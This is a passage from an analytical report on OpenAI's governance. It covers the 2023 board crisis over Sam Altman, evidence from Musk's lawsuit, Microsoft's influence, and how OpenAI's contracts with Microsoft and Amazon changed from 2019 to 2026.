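By Sunday the board was also discussing Altman's return. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 texts that Altman and Murati exchanged between that evening and Monday morning. D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a new board, but Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo his proposal didn't work and that they should prepare for "plan b". Murati replied that the directors were convinced Altman had to go. They appointed Emmett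 Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as their second interim chief executive in three days.

Late on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Microsoft extended the offer to every employee who wanted to follow them. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match any OpenAI employee's pay, as Fortune (2023) reported that week.

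More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter to the board, threatening to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The letter was at least partly planned, since Altman had asked Murati in their texts whether it was time to send it. She had answered that it wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

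The employees had a large sum of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital, possibly with others, had offered to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close at the beginning of December, and the buyers had not yet paid. Fortune (2023) wrote on the Monday that the sale was "as good as dead" unless Altman returned.

On Tuesday, while Shear talked to the board, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible directors. Altman asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella answered "No". Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive and investor, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon. The names became public in 2026, when Nadella testified and GeekWire published them from a newly unredacted exhibit.

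Altman eventually proposed a board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair it and handle an investigation into the dismissal. The economist Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join him, and D'Angelo would stay. Smith thought Summers too "mercurial" and the choice too risky. Altman said he would accept it and asked whether the Microsoft executives would too, and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. OpenAI announced the agreement that night. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

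### What the lawsuit decided and what its evidence can prove

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a nine-person jury rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation. The jurors found that he had sued after the three-year time limit. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

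The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, whether Microsoft had aided a breach. Neither Musk nor the companies can cite the verdict as a finding on whether Microsoft behaved properly in November 2023.

The evidence is still useful, though GeekWire cautions that the exhibits it read were a partial record, selected to support Musk's case. Text messages are good evidence of what their writers said at the time but much weaker evidence that it was true, and they leave out the many telephone calls that weekend. When Altman wrote that he and Nadella had rejected D'Angelo's proposal, he may have exaggerated Nadella's part to impress Murati.

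Even the order of events can be uncertain. Field places a text in which Murati calls the situation "very bad" at about 2:30 on Monday morning. Murati then describes Shear's appointment as still to come, but GeekWire reports that he already had the job on Sunday. The most likely explanation is that the exhibit uses another time zone.

The witnesses spoke about two years or more after the events, and all of them had something to protect. Nadella's company was a defendant. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to the loss of their board seats. Sutskever held an OpenAI stake worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. The testimony that was awkward for the person giving it is the most credible, such as Nadella's acknowledgment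 that he had objected to candidates for a nonprofit's board, or Sutskever's that he had relied on second-hand information.

### Microsoft's leverage

If Microsoft's leverage decided the outcome, one would expect the board to have held firm until Microsoft acted and given way soon afterwards, on terms that Microsoft wanted. Toner's testimony supports the first part of this prediction. Luciano-Adams reports her saying that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" for the directors, because it made the employees' threat to leave far more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

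Toner was talking about the best way to pursue the nonprofit's mission. An ordinary company's shareholders lose the same amount whether its researchers retire or join a company that stays out of its market, but a board like OpenAI's, whose mission concerns the effects of AI on everyone, has to consider what the researchers will build next. The directors might have accepted a smaller OpenAI if the staff had scattered. But if the staff moved together to Microsoft, they could continue the same work without a nonprofit overseeing them, so holding out would have done little even for the board's mission.

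The offer also had the features that should make a job offer most powerful even if no one accepts it. It kept the team together, promised to replace lost shares, and came from a company that could supply the computing power. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that buying out the staff's equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares and $29 billion with them. The lower figure was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI in total and averaged about $32 million per employee, though the shares were very unevenly distributed.

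Microsoft's expensive offer to hire OpenAI's staff was a credible threat, even though the company would have preferred a settlement. Once a mass departure seemed likely, its realistic choice was between paying for the staff and watching Google or Musk's xAI hire them. Nadella testified that hiring them was not what he preferred, but that the worst outcome would have been for them to go to Microsoft's competitors. He had described Microsoft as having taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire's report of his day in court. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's existing technology, which it could fall back on while the crisis lasted.

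The timing fits less well. Researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anything. On Sunday, Altman complained to Murati that the directors had been saying all weekend they wanted him back, so they seem to have wavered before Nadella's public announcement. But Altman had known about Microsoft's plans since Saturday evening and may have been using them in the talks. The directors also held out for two days after the announcement.

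Microsoft had limited influence over the new board. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates and that OpenAI initially chose none of them. When a lawyer asked Nadella what Microsoft could have done if the board had ignored its suggestions, he answered "None". Summers joined despite Smith's objection. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined, and Nadella agreed that he had opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. The texts don't show whether the outgoing directors would have accepted either of them anyway. They do suggest that Microsoft could keep out people with ties to its rivals, and that Altman did not want to settle without Microsoft's consent.

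Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said that Altman had started the conversation about directors and that he had wanted to help the board regain control of its employees. Blockport's *Nadella* reports McCauley's account that Nadella contacted directors and asked them to restore the previous leadership. Both may have told the truth, since Nadella could have asked for this without demanding it. But Microsoft was preparing to hire OpenAI's whole staff, so even a request would have put pressure on the board.

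Microsoft could have applied more pressure than it did. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents and reports no threat to cut off OpenAI's computing capacity or withhold money. The case therefore does not demonstrate a cloud provider's power over supply, although the directors knew how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft and may have considered that dependence without being told to.

### The employees' loyalty and money

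Some employees protested before Microsoft offered them anything, as would be expected if they were loyal to Altman. Pachocki and the others who quit on Friday did so before Microsoft had made any public offer to hire them. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which suggests that the board had badly misjudged their mood.

Employees would also have had a financial motive to want Altman back. The pending share sale gave them a reason to act quickly, before the buyers withdrew, and to prefer his return to a job at Microsoft. If he returned, they would get their money from the sale and would not have to trust a new employer to make up the loss. Microsoft's promise to replace their shares meant they would lose less money if they carried out their threat to leave.

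The letter cannot show which motive mattered more. About 97% of employees signed, leaving too few non-signers to compare with those who did, and nobody has published a breakdown of signatures by the value of employees' shares or how closely they worked with Altman. Some may also have signed only because their colleagues had, as in the walkout model described earlier.

Some employees clearly did not sign out of loyalty to Altman. Murati signed first although she had supplied much of the evidence against him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to take safety seriously, according to a report on Sarkari Forms. She backed Altman to protect the mission, so Microsoft's offer increased support for him even among people who did not want to accept it.

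Sutskever's motives are harder to determine. Lightcap's two estimates imply that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares when he changed sides. He testified that he had not worried about losing them and had changed his mind because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Piedmont Exedra reports that he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. If OpenAI had been destroyed, he would have lost his shares too, so it would be hard to tell from any message or testimony which loss he was trying to prevent.

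No one knows how many employees would have left. Moving hundreds of people to a new subsidiary would have raised difficult questions about visas, contracts and access to OpenAI's code. The directors had to judge the threat without testing it. They may have overestimated it, though the resignations on Friday and senior executives' signatures on the letter gave them reason to take it seriously.

### The board's preparation and explanation

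A third explanation is that the board lost because it had prepared badly and would not explain itself. If so, we would expect potential supporters to have drifted away because they had no reason to stay, and the board to have had no plan for keeping the company running. Most of the evidence fits. The directors gave Murati less than 24 hours to prepare and Microsoft at most 15 minutes. Their public statement contained no example of what Altman had done. Nadella said he asked for the reasons but never got a specific answer, and he guessed that jealousy or poor communication had led to the decision.

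Without an official explanation, others offered their own. In a Sunday morning email to Microsoft's senior executives, published by Internal Tech Emails (2026), Scott attributed the dismissal to growing friction between Sutskever and Altman. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". In their letter, the employees complained about how the board had dismissed Altman and about its replacement of Murati two days later.

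Murati's behaviour did particular damage. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate, and did not see that her own support would do that. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati never told her team that her complaints had contributed to the decision. If Toner is right, the board had an ally in the company who could have explained the dismissal to colleagues, but it did not secure her support before acting.

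The board also argued its case badly to the people it spoke to. Sutskever remembered a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and said that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. That position is defensible for a nonprofit whose purpose is to benefit humanity rather than to keep a particular company alive, but it gave executives with careers and savings in the company a strong reason to seek a different board.

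OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the earlier directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. It also found that the directors had acted in good faith but had not foreseen how far the decision would destabilise the company. According to the review, they had acted on a hurried timetable, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

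WilmerHale's criticism of the process is convincing because Sutskever independently testified that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced. The finding about safety is more open to dispute. Toner and McCauley said that Altman had misinformed them about safety reviews, which left them unable to oversee safety at all. They did not say that a particular model was dangerous. A summary that treats their complaint as a matter of trust can be accurate and still make it sound more personal than it was. The directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement that restored Altman, and McCauley had doubted Taylor's independence because he had long known Altman. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the incidents.

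The directors had reasons for acting quickly and in secret. Sutskever believed that Altman would stop them if warned, and later events suggest that he was right to fear Altman's ability to rally support. Giving Microsoft more notice might only have given Nadella more time to respond. But these reasons do not explain why the directors stayed silent after the vote. Once Altman knew, they could have published accounts of two or three of the incidents they later described under oath, unless their lawyers had advised against it.

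Better preparation would have helped most on Friday and Saturday, when employees were still deciding what to believe, but it could not have removed the share sale or Microsoft's interest in keeping the team together. Most plausibly, loyalty to Altman started the revolt, the board's silence let it spread, and Microsoft's offer turned it into a threat that the directors could not safely ignore. Toner's testimony is good evidence for the last step. There is too little evidence to say whether the board would have won if Microsoft had stayed neutral.

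### What the directors kept, and Microsoft's seat as an observer

The outgoing directors won some concessions because they still held the legal power to appoint their successors. Taylor testified that they formally appointed the new board. Sutskever's change of mind did not remove this power, because three of the four remaining directors still had not agreed to resign. The directors used it to obtain an investigation, keep D'Angelo on the board and keep Altman off it, at least for a time. Their formal authority was enough when they only had to withhold a signature, but it could not make employees follow a new chief executive.

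These gains did not last long. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in the November texts, joined the same month. Campbell testified that she had worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why he had suggested nobody with a safety background, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up".

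Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) points out that the nonprofit still controls the company, so a future board could in theory remove the chief executive, as the board did in 2023.

About a week after the settlement, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board. An observer can usually attend meetings and read the board's papers, so Microsoft would have learned of disputes sooner and been less likely to face another surprise like the one on 17 November. But an observer cannot block a decision, and directors can meet without one to discuss confidential matters.

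Microsoft gave up its board observer seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining its relationship with OpenAI. It told OpenAI that the role was no longer necessary because the new board had made enough progress. The regulators' interest was probably also a reason, since they could cite the seat as evidence of Microsoft's influence, and Microsoft could get most of the same information elsewhere. OpenAI decided to have no board observers and said it would instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors.

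## How OpenAI's contracts with its backers changed from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft had little need for a seat on OpenAI's board because its contracts already determined where OpenAI could run its models, who could sell them and how much of the revenue Microsoft collected. The two companies rewrote those contracts repeatedly between 2019 and 2026. OpenAI gained more commercial freedom as other backers became available, but its nonprofit board lost the power it had held since 2019 to end Microsoft's rights by declaring that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence.

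### Microsoft's first investments

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It added about $2 billion in 2021, and in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, it committed another $10 billion.

OpenAI had few alternatives at the start. Nadella testified that nobody else was willing to fund it, GeekWire reports. His claim helped Microsoft's defence, but it is plausible, since Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and a nonprofit could hardly raise billions from donors. Microsoft could have kept its machines for its own AI teams, but its position also weakened once it had committed them to OpenAI. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. In April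 2022 he wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, keep the rights to the software that ran IBM's personal computers. Nadella was worried about hold-up, the risk that OpenAI would exploit Microsoft's dependence on it, so Microsoft insisted on access to OpenAI's technology as well as a return on its money.

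The nonprofit protected itself partly by capping investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones. Anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's cap was lower but was set to grow. In a memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023, Brad Smith projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion, about seven times the investment. Under a footnote, that figure would rise by 20% a year from 2025, reaching about $190 billion after four years. With a cap that high, the nonprofit would receive something only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

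The second protection was the clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board alone would decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft's licence and other commercial rights would cover only technology developed before then. As written, this was an unusually strong control right, since the directors could exercise it without anyone else's cooperation.

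The AGI clause would have been hard to use. Its definition of AGI was vague enough for Microsoft to challenge in court, and OpenAI would have been fighting the company that supplied nearly all its computing power. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test in 2023, under which OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. A financial test is easier for a judge to apply, but it has little to do with safety, because a model could become dangerous long before it became that profitable.

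### Money that depended on a new corporate form

By 2024 new investors wanted shares without a cap. In October of that year, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in convertible notes at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not remove the caps and become a conventional for-profit company within two years.

SoftBank set an earlier deadline for OpenAI to restructure, 31 December 2025. At the end of March 2025 it disclosed that it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $300 billion. It planned to pass $10 billion of this on to other investors, though many accounts describe the full amount as SoftBank's. The first $10 billion was due in April and the other $30 billion at the end of the year. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the second payment could fall to $10 billion, halving the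 total to $20 billion.

OpenAI's management already wanted to restructure when SoftBank set these conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI had published a plan for a public benefit corporation that would run the business, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder no longer in control. SoftBank's deadline helped the executives who wanted this change, because a director who resisted it now had to justify giving up $20 billion to protect the mission. But the deadline weakened OpenAI's position with Microsoft and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose consent it needed, because they all knew the date and would not lose the $20 billion if OpenAI missed it.

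### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to change its structure because Microsoft could block the change under its contract. The change also required converting Microsoft's capped claim on profits into ordinary shares, which Microsoft could refuse to accept. Microsoft had already agreed in January 2025 to loosen its exclusive rights over OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere, but Microsoft had a right of first refusal, meaning it could choose to supply that capacity itself first.

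The talks became hostile in the spring. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to examine the contract. The companies were also arguing over whether Microsoft would get the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was trying to buy. Days later, the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was ready to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which ran until 2030. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, and each company had a reason to want its threat published.

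Microsoft's threat was more credible than OpenAI's. Without a new deal, Microsoft would have kept its licence, its cloud sales and its share of OpenAI's revenue, while SoftBank's deadline came closer. An antitrust complaint by OpenAI might have taken years to produce anything, and it would have unsettled the investors OpenAI was trying to satisfy. Neither company carried out its threat. Fortune (2025) reported that they signed a non-binding memorandum in September without disclosing the financial terms. The final agreement followed on 28 October.

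Microsoft received 27% of the new company, with no cap on its returns. It would have held 32.5% without the dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In return Microsoft consented to the restructuring, gave up its right of first refusal on computing, and allowed OpenAI to develop products jointly with other companies, GeekWire reports. According to Fortune (2025), the agreement lifted a limit dating from 2019 on OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

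OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that the company had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts now had to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

In hindsight, removing the caps was expensive for the nonprofit. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in late 2026, a 25% stake would be worth over $300 billion, far above Smith's projection even after several years of 20% increases. The nonprofit had a claim on the value above the caps under the old terms, and received 26% of the company and a warrant instead. But nobody could know in October 2025 how fast the valuation would rise, and the higher valuation partly depended on money that investors would not have provided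 with the caps in place.

The attorneys general bargained over different things. OpenAI has its headquarters in California and its legal home in Delaware, so both offices could have gone to court to stop it from moving charitable assets into a business on unfair terms. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices and with community leaders, OpenAI abandoned its plan to take control away from the nonprofit. In October the two offices allowed the restructuring on conditions:

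- The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint the for-profit company's directors.
- Its safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial returns.
- OpenAI has to warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also obtained OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had made "several changes" as a result of the talks, according to Fortune.

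The attorneys general were in a good position to bargain because they only had to withhold their consent, OpenAI could not get it from anyone else, and they had no investment to protect. The condition on safety decisions goes further than the general law on public benefit corporations. Its weakness is that the directors will usually decide which questions count as safety. If they treat a release date as a commercial matter, they can consider shareholders' interests.

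### Amazon's $50 billion and Microsoft's threat to sue

OpenAI used its new freedom almost immediately to sign a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon in November 2025, and on 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The companies had signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023, and GeekWire suggests that Microsoft's restrictions were one reason they did not make a deal sooner. If so, Amazon was a potential second supplier that OpenAI could not freely use during the crisis of November 2023.

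Alongside Amazon's investment, OpenAI agreed to expand its cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years, twice the size of the investment. It would use enough of Amazon's Trainium chips to draw two gigawatts of power, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. OpenAI announced that it had also agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's own products. Amazon became the only outside cloud company that could sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents.

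Amazon was to pay $15 billion by the end of March. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter agreement for the other $35 billion, allowed it to buy the remaining 50.9 million shares at any time until the end of 2028, at a fixed price that works out to about $688 each. Amazon had to buy them all if OpenAI listed its shares or met a milestone redacted in the published copy. It would pay the February price even if it bought after a listing, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

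The letter was therefore partly a promise to OpenAI and partly an option for Amazon. If OpenAI's value rose, Amazon could still buy at the old price. If its value fell and OpenAI neither went public nor met the milestone, Amazon could let the commitment expire.

Several events could also release Amazon or delay its payment, including OpenAI's insolvency, an agreement to sell the company and a missing regulatory approval. Two conditions concerned commercial agreements, and Amazon redacted both. The whole commitment would end if either company validly terminated their joint collaboration agreement, a separate contract that neither has published. Some journalists guessed that the hidden milestone was AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That makes the guess less likely but does not rule it out, because a payment could fall due at AGI without the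 deal ending there.

On the day of the announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their agreements had always allowed such partnerships. Less than three weeks later, Microsoft was considering suing OpenAI and Amazon, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). The dispute was over whether Amazon could offer Frontier without violating Microsoft's exclusive rights.

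Those rights covered "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which the connection ends after a program sends a request and receives a response. Amazon and OpenAI were building a "stateful" service that remembers earlier work and can act across several systems. A court would have had to decide whether this was a different product or the same access with memory added. Microsoft thought the arrangement might break the "spirit, if not the letter" of its contract, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership*. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We will sue them if they breach it," according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026).

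Microsoft could have hurt OpenAI with such a case even without winning it. If the lawsuit had delayed the collaboration with Amazon for long enough, OpenAI might also have lost the $35 billion. One of the redacted conditions in Amazon's letter refers to a "Specified Event", which could start and later end, and which OpenAI had to report within two business days after its senior managers learned of it. A lawsuit by Microsoft would fit that description, but so would many other things, such as a regulator's investigation.

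Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had told prospective investors that its close ties to Microsoft were a risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. A lawsuit between the two companies would have made that sale harder and reduced the value of Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, so both had a reason to settle.

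### The amendment of April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI settled on 27 April 2026 and published identical summaries of their amended agreement (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, although new products still come to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total limit, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue it earns from OpenAI's models.

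The companies left out the percentage and the limit. Quartz, citing CNBC's source, gives the percentage as 20%, and GeekWire cites a report in The Information that the limit is $38 billion.

| Term | Original deals, 2019–2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying OpenAI's computing | Microsoft only (right of first refusal from January 2025) | No right of first refusal; OpenAI buys $250 billion more from Azure | Microsoft is the "primary" cloud partner |
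| Selling access to OpenAI's models | Exclusive to Azure among outside clouds | Still exclusive to Azure for basic programming access | Any cloud, with Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Only technology that precedes AGI | Models and products through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has AGI | OpenAI's board | An independent panel verifies OpenAI's declaration | No longer affects payments |
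| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | Same share until the panel verifies AGI | Same share through 2030, reportedly 20% and at most $38 billion |
| Limit on Microsoft's investment return | Yes, rising over time | None | None |

The limit on payments may save OpenAI tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*. If the 20% applies to all of that revenue and the $38 billion covers payments from 2026 on, OpenAI would owe $7 billion for 2026 and $21 billion for 2027, and would reach the limit during 2028. PitchBook (2026) also expects this around 2028. Without a limit, OpenAI would owe about $91 billion by the end of 2030, even if revenue stopped growing after 2027. On those assumptions, Microsoft gave up about $53 billion. Microsoft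 owns a quarter of OpenAI and gets part of this back through the value of its shares, so the concession cost it less than it would have cost a supplier without a stake.

OpenAI gained commercially as well. Quartz reports that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's head of revenue, had told staff in a memo that month that the old terms limited the company's ability to reach business customers. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google when Microsoft gave its official permission. OpenAI had in effect exercised a disputed right before obtaining it, which left Microsoft to choose between suing and consenting in return for concessions.

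Soon afterwards, Amazon invested the outstanding $35 billion, paying $13.7 billion between April and June and $21.3 billion in July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon gave no reason, but the first payment came in the same quarter as Microsoft's consent, which suggests that Amazon had been waiting for it. Under the letter's terms, a milestone or listing would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares together, so the first instalment was probably a voluntary purchase, or the part for which Amazon had regulatory approval. Amazon may also have thought the shares were a bargain at the February price, but that would not fully explain why it paid so soon, since it could have kept its option to buy them until the end of 2028.

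The amendment strengthens the case that a second supplier improves a company's terms when it can already provide something. For years OpenAI could point to other cloud providers that might serve it, but Microsoft kept its exclusive rights. Microsoft gave up the last of those rights after Amazon had signed a contract, promised money and begun building a product. However, Amazon may not have been the only cause, because Microsoft had invested in Anthropic in late 2025 and so also depended less on OpenAI than before.

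The important change for the board's mission was that the payment terms no longer depended on AGI. There is a good argument for this change, because the decision to declare AGI matters for safety and is better made without so much money at stake. If declaring AGI would save OpenAI billions of dollars, its directors would have a financial reason to declare it early, and Microsoft would have a financial reason to dispute the declaration, whether or not the technology qualified.

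But the original clause also limited what a backer could do with OpenAI's most capable systems. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 however capable the models become. The board can still refuse to release a model, and the attorneys general's conditions protect that power. It can no longer declare AGI to deny Microsoft, the company's largest outside shareholder, a model that OpenAI has decided to use itself. OpenAI had largely conceded this in October 2025 in exchange for Microsoft's consent to the restructuring. It is not clear that anyone in the talks defended the clause for the sake of the mission rather than for bargaining leverage.

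### The postponed stock market listing

OpenAI took the first formal step towards a listing on 8 June 2026, when it gave US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, reports that the company wanted the option of going public quickly but thought some of its plans were easier to carry out while private. It also arranged for employees to sell shares at the current valuation of $852 billion, which reduced the pressure to list so that they could cash out.

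By the end of June, OpenAI was reportedly considering delaying its IPO until 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, attributed this to Altman's wish for a valuation of at least $1 trillion. In September, Altman confirmed the delay and said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that market conditions were not the reason. The accounts differ on motive, but an executive hoping for a higher price would have good reason not to say so.

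OpenAI's private fundraising that autumn suggests that investors had become more cautious. Radar Digital, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI sought in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but later lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by early November, as Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) also reported. At the start of December, OpenAI was giving investors more time to join and planned to list in the first half of 2027.

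OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, so $11 billion would cover about three months. It announced $122 billion of committed capital in March and can also borrow, so it is not necessarily about to run out of money. But investors can now buy shares in Anthropic instead, which have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, compared with about $13.5 billion at OpenAI, according to the *Financial Times*. If new investors demand conditions, OpenAI's directors will be less able to refuse than they were in March.

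A listing would change whom the board depends on. Thousands of public shareholders cannot act together to threaten the board as Microsoft or Amazon can alone, and they would provide OpenAI with money without also selling it computing power. But a falling share price would put steady pressure on directors who delayed a profitable model. A listing would not by itself give the new shareholders the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

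### Who did the bargaining, and what remains secret

Executives did most of the visible bargaining. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told CNBC that he and Altman had talked "for a while" before their deal. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, signed Amazon's letter on behalf of OpenAI Group. In it, OpenAI Group guaranteed that it had taken "all necessary corporate action" to authorise the agreement. This almost certainly included a board vote, since directors of a Delaware company must normally approve a new issue of shares.

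The vote shows only that the directors had formal authority. OpenAI has not published minutes or any other record of whether they changed a term, asked for alternatives or set limits before the talks began. They may have done all of this in private. Taylor, the chair, was more visible in the talks with the attorneys general, which produced the clearest protections for the mission.

The nonprofit was also poorly equipped to examine the deals independently. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he was not aware of the nonprofit having any full-time employees before March 2026. By then it had agreed to the restructuring, and OpenAI Group had signed with Amazon. The nonprofit's directors could hire outside lawyers and bankers, but for day-to-day knowledge of the business they apparently relied on the managers whose agreements they were reviewing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such reliance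 tends to leave real authority with the managers.

Outsiders cannot see the terms that would matter most in a dispute. Amazon published its commitment letter but redacted the funding milestone, the definition of a material breach and the events that could delay payment. It said the redacted information was not material, which in a securities filing means not important to Amazon's investors. But Amazon is so large that a term trivial to it could still be decisive for OpenAI's board. Now that Amazon has paid, the conditions in the letter no longer apply, but the unpublished collaboration and cloud agreements continue. If either of them penalises OpenAI for withdrawing a model or delivering it late, holding back an unsafe model could be expensive, and only insiders can calculate how expensive.

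Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the amended contract, and PitchBook notes that they have not disclosed what replaces the revenue share after 2030. They also have not said whether Microsoft still has access to OpenAI's research methods, which the October 2025 terms treated separately from OpenAI's models. A public prospectus should settle some of this, because US rules require companies to describe their main risks and file their most important contracts. OpenAI could still ask to keep individual terms confidential, as Amazon did.

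## How Anthropic's share classes limit its backers' votes

Unlike OpenAI, which has put off publishing a prospectus, Anthropic has published one, so outsiders can work out how many votes its shareholders have. Amazon and Google have large stakes but no vote on general matters. In 2023 Anthropic gave a group of trustees the right to elect some of its directors, and in 2026, just before listing its shares, it gave its seven co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote.

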